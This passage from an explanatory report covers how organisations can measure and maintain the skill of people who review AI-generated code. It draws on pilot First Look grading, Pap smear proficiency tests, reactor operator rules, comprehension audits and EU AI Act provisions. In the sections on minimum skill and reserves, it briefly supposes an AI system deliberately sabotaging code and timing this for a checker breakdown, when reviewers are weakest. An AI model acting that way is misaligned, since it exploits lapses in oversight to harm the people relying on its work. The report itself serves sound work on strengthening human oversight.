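Crothers and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which readers called 1% of high-grade slides negative during the first two years of the graded test, below the 1.2% to 2.2% predicted from the educational programme's results. A lower threshold for flagging slides would produce both this lower miss rate and the additional false alarms on normal slides. However, the organisers had also removed some badly performing slides by then, and some people who had failed were no longer taking part.

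### Objections, and the proposal that failed

Professional bodies opposed the test from the start. Birdsong and colleagues objected to its uneven slides and to the five-point deduction, which they considered unjustified. They also objected to testing individuals at all, because readers normally consult one another about difficult slides. Crothers and colleagues found that laboratories answering jointly gave fewer false alarms than individuals did, which lends this objection some support. But testing only laboratories would hide weak individuals. CMS points out that Maryland found higher failure rates among pathologists working without cytotechnologists, a difference that laboratory-wide scores would probably have concealed.

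Another objection resembles the problem of AI reviewers who normally work with a checker. By 2006, many laboratories were using computer systems that scan a slide and direct the reader to suspicious areas. Birdsong and colleagues argued that the traditional test no longer matched those readers' normal working conditions, but the makers of the systems said the systems were not ready for use in testing. A test without the computer did not measure daily work realistically, but only such a test could show whether readers could still manage without it.

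Birdsong and colleagues also wanted to lengthen the interval from one year to five, because they knew of no evidence that reading ability deteriorates after a year. Nagy went further, telling the panel that the ability doesn't diminish over time. The evidence for this was weak. New York's failure rate didn't change significantly when the state moved from annual testing to testing every two years in 1978, but a failure rate on a short test measures skill only roughly. The claim also concerned people who read slides regularly, so it may not hold for people who have handed part of the reading to a machine.

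In 2006, the panel recommended a 20-slide test every three years, with no automatic failure for a single missed lesion. A January 2009 CMS proposal would have doubled the test to 20 slides and required it every two years (CMS, 2009). The College of American Pathologists urged the agency to withdraw the proposal. The College's president wrote in a letter that the agency's efforts had produced a programme that "fails to measure competency" (quoted in CAP Today, *On cytology PT, CAP enlightens CMS*, 2009).

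CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Testing* reports that the agency received 690 submissions and that most of the comments in them asked it to replace the test with continuing education. The law didn't allow that, so CMS (2011) announced in April that it was dropping the proposal. The ten-slide annual test, which hardly anyone had defended, therefore stayed in force.

A few improvements came through guidance instead. *In mandated cytology PT, fatal flaws remain* (Lane, 2011) lists a requirement to try slides out on ordinary readers before using them, feedback on wrong answers, and a change of wording from "fail" to a score below 90. The rules may still change, as the government asked in July 2026 for comments on its laboratory regulations, including the use of remote observation to assess staff competency, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Request for Information; Clinical Laboratory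 Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Regulations* (2026).

### First Look: grading pilots before they practise

US airlines can replace the traditional fixed hours of pilot training with an Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), which trains pilots until they meet a defined standard. *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), a Federal Aviation Administration circular, describes how these programmes work. Pilots train at least once every 12 months or so, and the airline covers every task in the job over a cycle of up to 24 months.

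In a simulator session, pilots can repeat manoeuvres until they are proficient. This is good training, but it makes the final grade a poor measure of decline, because pilots finish at the required standard whether they needed one attempt or four.

*First Look* solves this problem by grading pilots at the start of a session. The federal regulation on these programmes defines it as an assessment of selected flight tasks before any briefing, training or practice on them in that session. Its stated purpose is to find trends of declining proficiency that are due partly to the time between sessions.

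Suppose an airline grades one manoeuvre on the five-point scale that FAA gives as an example, where 1 is unsatisfactory and 5 is excellent:

| Average grade for the fleet | First Look | End of session |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Year 2 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Year 3 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

The pilots' average fell by 0.5 points between the first and second sessions and by 0.9 between the second and third. Practice restored it each time, so an airline that recorded only the final grades would see no change in three years. Some of each drop is the warm-up wearing off, because the final grade comes straight after practice. Comparing First Look grades from one year to the next avoids this and shows a decline of 0.4 points.

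First Look may still understate the loss of skill, because pilots can study at home beforehand. Its results also usually describe a fleet rather than individual pilots, because the FAA lets airlines sample some tasks instead of testing every pilot on all of them, provided the sample is large enough to give reasonable assurance that pilots as a group remain proficient.

The choice of tasks also matters. The FAA's chart mentions First Look as one way of sampling tasks that pilots keep up through ordinary flying. Pilots need training or evaluation every 12 months on critical tasks that they don't practise at work. They are most likely to forget how to do these tasks, but an airline that only provides training learns little about how fast their skills fade. In *A Guide to the Evaluation Aspects of Entering AQP*, Johnson and Goldsmith describe First Look evaluations that include abandoned takeoffs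 and engine failures during takeoff, which most pilots rarely or never experience on a real flight.

The results can also help an airline decide how often to train. The FAA will extend a cycle to as much as 36 months if the airline shows that its pilots keep their skills under the present schedule and that there is a rational basis for expecting no dangerous loss under a longer one. Results from 12-month gaps can't show what happens after 18 months, so the safest way to find out would be to lengthen the gap for a random group of pilots first and compare their First Look grades with everyone else's.

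Airlines also use *line checks*, in which an evaluator observes a real flight, because simulator sessions don't show how pilots behave on an ordinary day. With FAA approval, an airline can make these checks random and unannounced. The airline must then check every captain at least once every 24 months, and each year it must conduct at least half as many checks as it has captains. A line check can reveal careless habits, but the evaluator can't create an emergency on a flight with passengers.

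### Calibrating the evaluators

First Look grades are human judgements, so the average may change because the evaluators grade differently, not because the pilots perform differently. Johnson and Goldsmith, who developed software for this purpose in the 1990s, recommend regular calibration sessions. The airline films crews acting out good and bad performances. Four to six senior evaluators agree on a reference grade for each item and drop any item they can't agree on. The other evaluators then watch the film and grade it independently. Afterwards, everyone discusses the results and replays the disputed parts.

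Johnson and Goldsmith use three statistics: the average correlation between an evaluator's grades and those of each colleague, the correlation between the evaluator's grades and the reference grades, and the average absolute difference from the reference grades. Only the third can detect an evaluator who is uniformly generous. Someone who grades every performance exactly one point too high has a perfect correlation with the reference grades but an average absolute difference of 1.

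Signed differences are better than absolute ones for tracking a trend. An evaluator who is one point too generous on half the items and one point too harsh on the rest has the same average absolute difference as one who is a point too generous on every item, but only the second would shift the fleet's average. To check whether evaluators as a group have become more generous, an airline can show each new group an old film, much as school testing programs have stored answers scored again.

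The grading scale affects how much the data can show. Johnson and Goldsmith found that evaluators could reliably distinguish three or four levels of acceptable performance, but when the scale had only two levels, they rated almost everything acceptable. The FAA requires a scale finer than pass or fail for individual items, although the evaluation as a whole is still graded pass or fail.

Airlines store the grades without pilots' names, which allows them to follow a fleet's average month by month. Pilots and evaluators may accept detailed grading more readily if the records cannot damage anyone's career. But the airline can't tell whether a falling average comes from turnover or lost skill unless each pilot keeps the same anonymous code from year to year.

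### Manual flying

Federal rules also require an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Airlines with an AQP can propose an equivalent, and pilots who fall short can regain their eligibility in a training module. However, a pilot can meet the requirement while the autopilot flies nearly everything between takeoff and landing.

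In a 2016 audit, the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA had no sufficient process for assessing pilots' manual flying skills or their ability to monitor automation, and was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Since 2019, airline pilots have had to practise several manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight and flying without reliable airspeed readings. This guarantees some practice but doesn't show how much they get at work. Airlines could measure that using modern flight recorders, which log whether the autopilot is on.

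Automation may put pilots' thinking skills at more risk than their hand-flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Reviewing AI work consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking. The study was small and had no earlier baseline, so it can't prove that the pilots had lost these abilities.

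### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor operators to practise a minimum amount and to take regular tests. Under section 55.53 of its regulations, an operator at a power plant must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete at least 40 hours on shift under the direction of a licensed operator before working independently again. Those hours include a full tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over between shifts.

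A shift minimum keeps operators familiar with the plant but doesn't keep them ready for emergencies, because a well-run reactor may go years without one. Section 55.59 therefore requires back-to-back retraining programmes of no more than two years each. Operators practise startups and accidents such as a loss of coolant, usually in a simulator. They must pass a comprehensive written exam in each programme and a yearly operating test in which they carry out a broad sample of the job's tasks.

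The regulations forbid anyone to compromise the integrity of an exam or test, but set no numerical limit on how often a plant may reuse a scenario. They also don't require plants to test operators before each year's retraining. A plant that tests only after retraining will learn which operators are competent now, but not what they had forgotten. Plants usually write their own tests, so scores may be higher than last year's simply because the scenarios were easier.

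### Comparing the evidence on decline

| | What the results can show | What can hide or imitate a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Pap smear test | A change in accuracy across thousands of readers | Removal of slides that readers get wrong; departure of people who fail |
| First Look | How much skill a fleet loses between sessions, and whether the loss is growing | Changes in evaluators' standards; turnover among pilots |
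| Reactor operating test | Whether each operator meets the standard this year | Retraining just before the test; scenarios of unequal difficulty |

First Look comes closest to measuring what an organisation needs to know about the people who review its AI's work. Its timing is easy to copy, since an organisation whose reviewers take a refresher course every year should simply give the unaided test before the course. The tasks are harder to copy. An airline can grade the same engine failure every year, because a pilot who knows that an engine will fail still has to control the aircraft. But a reviewer who already knows which code change is faulty has nothing left to find, so each test needs new cases and some way to tell whether they are as hard as the old ones.

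## Setting a minimum and acting on the results

Regulators set the standards that Pap smear readers, pilots and reactor operators have to meet. An organisation that tests its own AI reviewers usually has to set the standard itself and decide what it will do if reviewers don't meet it. The Angoff method, which professional boards use, ties the standard to what colleagues can do. Colleagues' abilities may decline, so for AI oversight it makes more sense to base the standard on the harm that missed faults would cause.

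### From a detection target to a minimum score

In the running example, 20 of the 1,000 changes that the coding system writes each year contain a serious fault. If the checker broke down for three months, reviewers would face about five faulty changes without it. A company that could tolerate one of the five reaching customers would need its reviewers to find 80% of faults. The company would also have to decide how many false alarms it can handle. If reviewers wrongly rejected 5% of sound changes, that would be about 12 of the quarter's 245, and at 20% it would be about 49.

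The two figures together give the minimum d′:

minimum d′ = z(detection target) − z(tolerated false-alarm rate)

For 80% and 5%, that is 0.84 + 1.65, or 2.49. Gan and Gan square this figure and subtract the baseline evidence, 0.25 in their illustration. The rest is the skill that reviewers need if the checker contributes nothing:

| Share of faults to detect | Skill needed at 5% false alarms | Skill needed at 20% false alarms |
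|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 5.93 | 2.58 |
| 90% | 8.31 | 4.26 |
| 99% | 15.5 | 9.8 |

Raising the target from 50% to 90% more than triples the skill needed at a 5% false-alarm rate. Tolerating more false alarms greatly lowers the skill needed, provided someone has time to deal with them. Gan and Gan consider the 99% target for deliberate sabotage by an AI system, where a single success could be serious. At that target, they expect other protections, such as delaying a decision or suspending a service, to matter more.

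### Keeping enough skill in reserve

Reviewers who just meet the minimum on the day the checker fails will soon fall below it if they go on losing skill before new training takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, the required skill is 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails first counts four periods later. The team therefore has to get through four periods on the skill it already has:

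| Skill in each period | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that starts at 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Team that starts at 1.372 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The team needs a starting stock of skill equal to the requirement divided by the share of skill that remains when training takes effect, here 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37. This grows quickly with the delay. If training took eight periods to have an effect, the team would need 1 / 0.9⁷, or about 2.1.

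The same calculation works for a detection rate. To keep finding at least 50% of faults at a 5% false-alarm rate, reviewers need a skill of 2.46 in the fourth period and therefore 3.37 in the first. That corresponds to finding about 60% of faults when the checker fails.

An organisation may need less than this. If training already under way adds 0.1 each period, a team that starts at 1 stays at 1. Working without the checker may also restore some skill, and outside experts may arrive before the new training takes effect. Departures increase the need, because they count as lost skill. The 10% loss and the four-period delay are illustrations, so an organisation has to estimate its own loss rate from repeated tests and its own delay from how long earlier trainees took to become competent.

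### How a better checker can leave people less prepared

Gan and Gan also simulated organisations that decide how much practice and training to pay for, weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors. Their staff lose 15% of their skill each period without practice or training, and their checkers are out of action a fifth of the time. The organisations differ only in how good the checker is:

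| Checker | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Replacing the weakest checker with the best raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. But when the checker first fails after a long period of working, the same change lowers detection from 75.0% to 21.5%. While the best checker works, extra human skill prevents very few errors, so the organisation stops paying for routine practice and keeps only a little training. Its staff are then not much better than untrained people, who would detect 12.6%. They recover most of the difference within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding their skill at once, and in this simulation new training takes effect in the next period.

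These percentages are outputs of a model whose settings Gan and Gan chose for illustration. They didn't measure them in any real organisation.

The model's result depends on human skill becoming less valuable as the checker improves. It can fail if interpreting the checker's output takes expertise, since a better checker then makes skilled reviewers more useful. Even if the reviewer's and checker's evidence simply adds together, the result can fail when the organisation tolerates a false alarm rate of less than about 2.3% and the checker, with only the baseline evidence to help it, detects fewer than half of the errors. A training programme that replaces the lost practice could also prevent the decline. The reserve calculation needs only a target, a rate of loss and a delay, and none of these assumptions about checkers.

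Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest, and its total costs are lower. Whether it should still have to meet a minimum depends on how bad the worst moments are. An AI system that timed its sabotage for the start of a breakdown would face reviewers who miss almost four faults in five. Setting a minimum also doesn't require estimating how often the checker will fail, which an organisation's own history rarely shows. In the simulation, requiring enough skill to detect 50% of errors at any time adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one.

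### What to do when a score falls

Measurement error makes a score near the minimum ambiguous. Suppose a team of 20 needs a true average d′ of 1.90, which corresponds to the 60% detection rate above. If each reviewer's score has a standard error of 0.25 and equating adds a shared error of 0.1 across the team, the average has a standard error of about 0.11. The team would have to score about 2.1 before the organisation could be 95% confident that it meets the requirement. A sensible plan therefore includes a warning level above the minimum. It also sets the response to each level before anyone knows the results, because people facing a release deadline will find reasons to doubt a bad result.

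Once the organisation has ruled out a harder test version, turnover and low effort as causes of a poor result, it needs a measure that works immediately, since retraining takes time. The obvious choice is to add a second reviewer. If two reviewers each find 50% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound changes, and either can stop a change, together they find 75% of faults and wrongly stop almost 10% of sound changes, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. Two people who learned the job together and use the same tools will miss many of the same faults, so the second reviewer should preferably come from another team.

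Reviewers can also lower their threshold for flagging. In Gan and Gan's simulation, accepting 20% false alarms instead of 5% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% when the best checker first fails. Releasing changes more slowly gives reviewers more time for each one, and releasing them to a few customers first limits the damage from a missed fault. But extra time does little for an engineer who can't recognise the fault. If reviewers have lost the ability to judge encryption code, the company can stop the AI system from changing that code until they regain that ability.

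Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give similar advice for organisations whose staff no longer understand enough to oversee an AI system. These organisations can redesign how people work with the system, narrow the human role (for instance by adding a second review), or give the responsibility to a team capable of overseeing it.

The slower remedies are practice and training. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing the system used for reactor operators, which combines minimum practice, regular tests and a supervised return for people who fall short. They would base the amount of practice on a detection target instead of a number of hours. As an inexpensive form of practice, the engineer can judge one change in ten before seeing the checker's marks, then compare the two. The engineer learns from the differences, and the checker still protects customers. Lin and colleagues similarly propose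 asking people to state their assumptions before they see the AI's output, but warn that people may start typing whatever satisfies the prompt. Training suits a specific gap found by the test, such as one kind of fault that most reviewers miss. Whichever remedy the organisation chooses, it should check the result with an unaided test on new cases.

### Incentives, independence and fairness

Rewards and penalties can change a score without changing anyone's skill. A bonus for each fault found encourages reviewers to flag everything, while a penalty for delays encourages them to approve. Managers can also raise a team's average by having weaker reviewers take leave on test day. If reviewers' true d′ has a standard deviation of 0.4, the absence of the five weakest members of a team of 30 raises the average by about 0.12. The tester should record who was absent and test them later. Lin and colleagues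 recommend that performance measures give credit for time spent reconstructing the AI's reasoning and referring problems upwards. This would offset the usual pressure for speed, though it also encourages people to take longer than they need.

An organisation may prefer a low minimum if it bears only part of the harm from its errors. In Gan and Gan's simulation with the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. When the checker first fails, the organisation that bears 30% detects 23% of errors, compared with 50% for the one that bears all of the harm.

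Someone with no stake in the score should hold the case bank, choose the cases and report the results. That excludes the reviewers' managers, the developers of the checker and whoever sets release dates. A small company could use an outside body that serves several companies, but outsiders have conflicts of interest too. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that an external auditor may depend on the audited company for income or for access to its models. Their strongest remedy is a compulsory audit by a party the company doesn't choose.

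To treat reviewers fairly, an organisation first needs to acknowledge how often the test will misjudge them. Suppose the minimum d′ is 1.65 and a test has a standard error of 0.25. A reviewer whose true d′ is 1.90 will fail 16% of the time, and one whose true d′ is 1.40 will pass 16% of the time. Letting reviewers who fail take the test again, as Pap smear readers can, cuts the better reviewer's chance of failing to 2.5% but raises the weaker one's chance of passing to 29%. An organisation should instead give both reviewers two tests and act on their average scores, which reduces both error rates from 16% to about 8%.

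Reviewers should know in advance what the test covers, who will see their scores and what happens if they score low. A reasonable arrangement is to show individual scores only to the reviewer and the tester, give managers the team's average, and tell a manager about an individual only after a second test confirms that the person is below the minimum. In a team of four, even the average reveals a good deal about individual scores. The scores should not affect pay or promotion. A confirmed low score still has to affect which work the person approves alone, and a period of supervised reviewing can do this without punishing anyone.

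### Minimum comprehension and oral audits

Lin and colleagues call their proposed minimum the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*, the least understanding a person in a particular role must keep for their oversight to be more than a formality. The person has to be able to check whether an output is right and not merely plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, so a single average score would be misleading. For software engineers, Lin and colleagues suggest unaided exercises such as diagnosing an inserted bug or tracing the causes of a past incident.

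They leave each institution to specify what people in a given role must understand, and they argue that oversight tends to collapse abruptly below the threshold. That claim rests more on argument than measurement, and in Gan and Gan's model unaided detection falls smoothly as skill declines. A failure could still look abrupt, because a good checker hides the loss of skill until the checker fails. But if the decline is smooth, testing can't reveal where the minimum lies, so someone has to choose it based on how many missed faults are acceptable.

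Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of minimum comprehension into a procedure for AI companies that automate their own research. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors are testing what the staff understood when they approved the work, so anything learned just before the meeting doesn't count.

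A team meets the standard if, for every important aspect of the work, at least one member can give an adequate answer. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field understands. The auditors then give the team a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a fail. A fail pauses every release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem, and a unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. Staff can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Failing must not lead to discipline or affect anyone's performance review, and auditors should make allowances for anxiety, disability and limited fluency in the language.

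Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits would probably reveal a problem. If a share f of all work would fail an audit, n audits have a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. At 5%, even a 90% chance requires 45 audits, so auditors would also have to look for signs of trouble, such as little evidence of human review.

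Finding one failure is much easier than showing that understanding has declined. Suppose the true failure rate doubles from 10% one year to 20% the next, with 22 audits in each year. The expected number of failures rises only from about two to about four, and the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

An oral examination on people's own work and a standardised test answer different questions:

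| | Oral examination on own work | Standardised unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The team's latest real work | Cases that someone else selected |
| Main result | Whether the team understands what it approved | How often reviewers detect faults |
| Comparison between years | Difficult, because the work, questions and auditors all change | Possible with anchor cases |
| Easiest way to cheat | Studying the work after approving it | Remembering or sharing cases |

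The oral examination stays relevant because its questions are always about the current AI system's output, and follow-up questions can expose memorized answers. But it produces no hit rate or false-alarm rate, and an engineer could explain a change fluently and still have missed the fault in it. The collective standard can also hide a decline. If five people understood a system last year and only one does now, the team passes both times.

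A company that held such audits could make them easier to compare by recording how many people could answer each question. It could also have new auditors grade recordings of old meetings, to check for drift in the grading. Bodkin and colleagues recommend auditing some work chosen at random and reporting those results separately from the results of audits prompted by a warning sign. Otherwise the failure rate would rise whenever auditors got better at finding weak teams.

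No company has yet tried a comprehension audit. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would carry out at least 22 audits over three months, taking about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. The auditors would grade separately and would need at least 90% agreement for the pilot to succeed. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot finds few problems, nobody will know whether staff understand their work well or the audits are bad at detecting when they don't.

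### What the law and standards require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) describes the provisions as they stood in a nearly final text. Overseers must be able, among other things, to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or reverse the system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how these people should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they remain competent when an automated tool is unavailable.

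That leaves open what would count as compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways to test for it. An assessor could work through a checklist, checking, for example, that overseers have adequate training and a stop button. Or the assessor could watch overseers work for a set time and record whether they detect and correct faulty outputs. An overseer who had lost most of their skill could pass the checklist but would probably do badly in the practical test.

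Neither article applies yet, because a 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Steptoe's law firm summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

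The same law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), weakened a more general duty. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff were sufficiently "AI literate". Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers made the change partly because of the burden on smaller companies.

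Many reviewers will fall outside Articles 14 and 26. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, so an ordinary AI coding tool would usually not count as high-risk. AI companies' in-house research systems may also be exempt. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development.

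Technical standards may eventually add detail. A company that follows the EU's official "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Companies can already be certified for how they manage AI under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Bodkin and colleagues say it checks whether management processes exist but doesn't address what staff understand. In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers staff proficiency, training, oversight processes and continuing evaluation. Gan and Gan see their contribution as linking such activities to a specific level of detection and how long it must last.

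### What AI developers publish

AI developers publish much more about how far they have automated their work than about the people who check it. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the results. OpenAI has published figures on productivity, the use of coding agents and how often people have to intervene. According to Bodkin and colleagues, none of the companies' measures addresses whether staff understand the work, and neither company has said what level on any measure would make it slow down.

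The intervention rate comes closest, but like the override rate it is hard to interpret. An engineer who steps in may have read the code and seen a mistake, or may only have noticed that the program crashed. Individual accounts suggest some staff now read very little code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Public software projects offer some indirect evidence. Bodkin and colleagues examined changes to more than 2,000 open-source repositories, most of them from AI developers. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of comments that human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with detectable AI use and by 54% for other changes. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor's code output almost tripled. Reviewers may therefore have written about as many comments as before, spread over far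 more code. This suggests that they gave each line less attention, but it doesn't show that they became worse at finding faults.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither commitment includes testing what staff understand, but evaluators with that access could run comprehension audits or unaided tests if the companies agreed.
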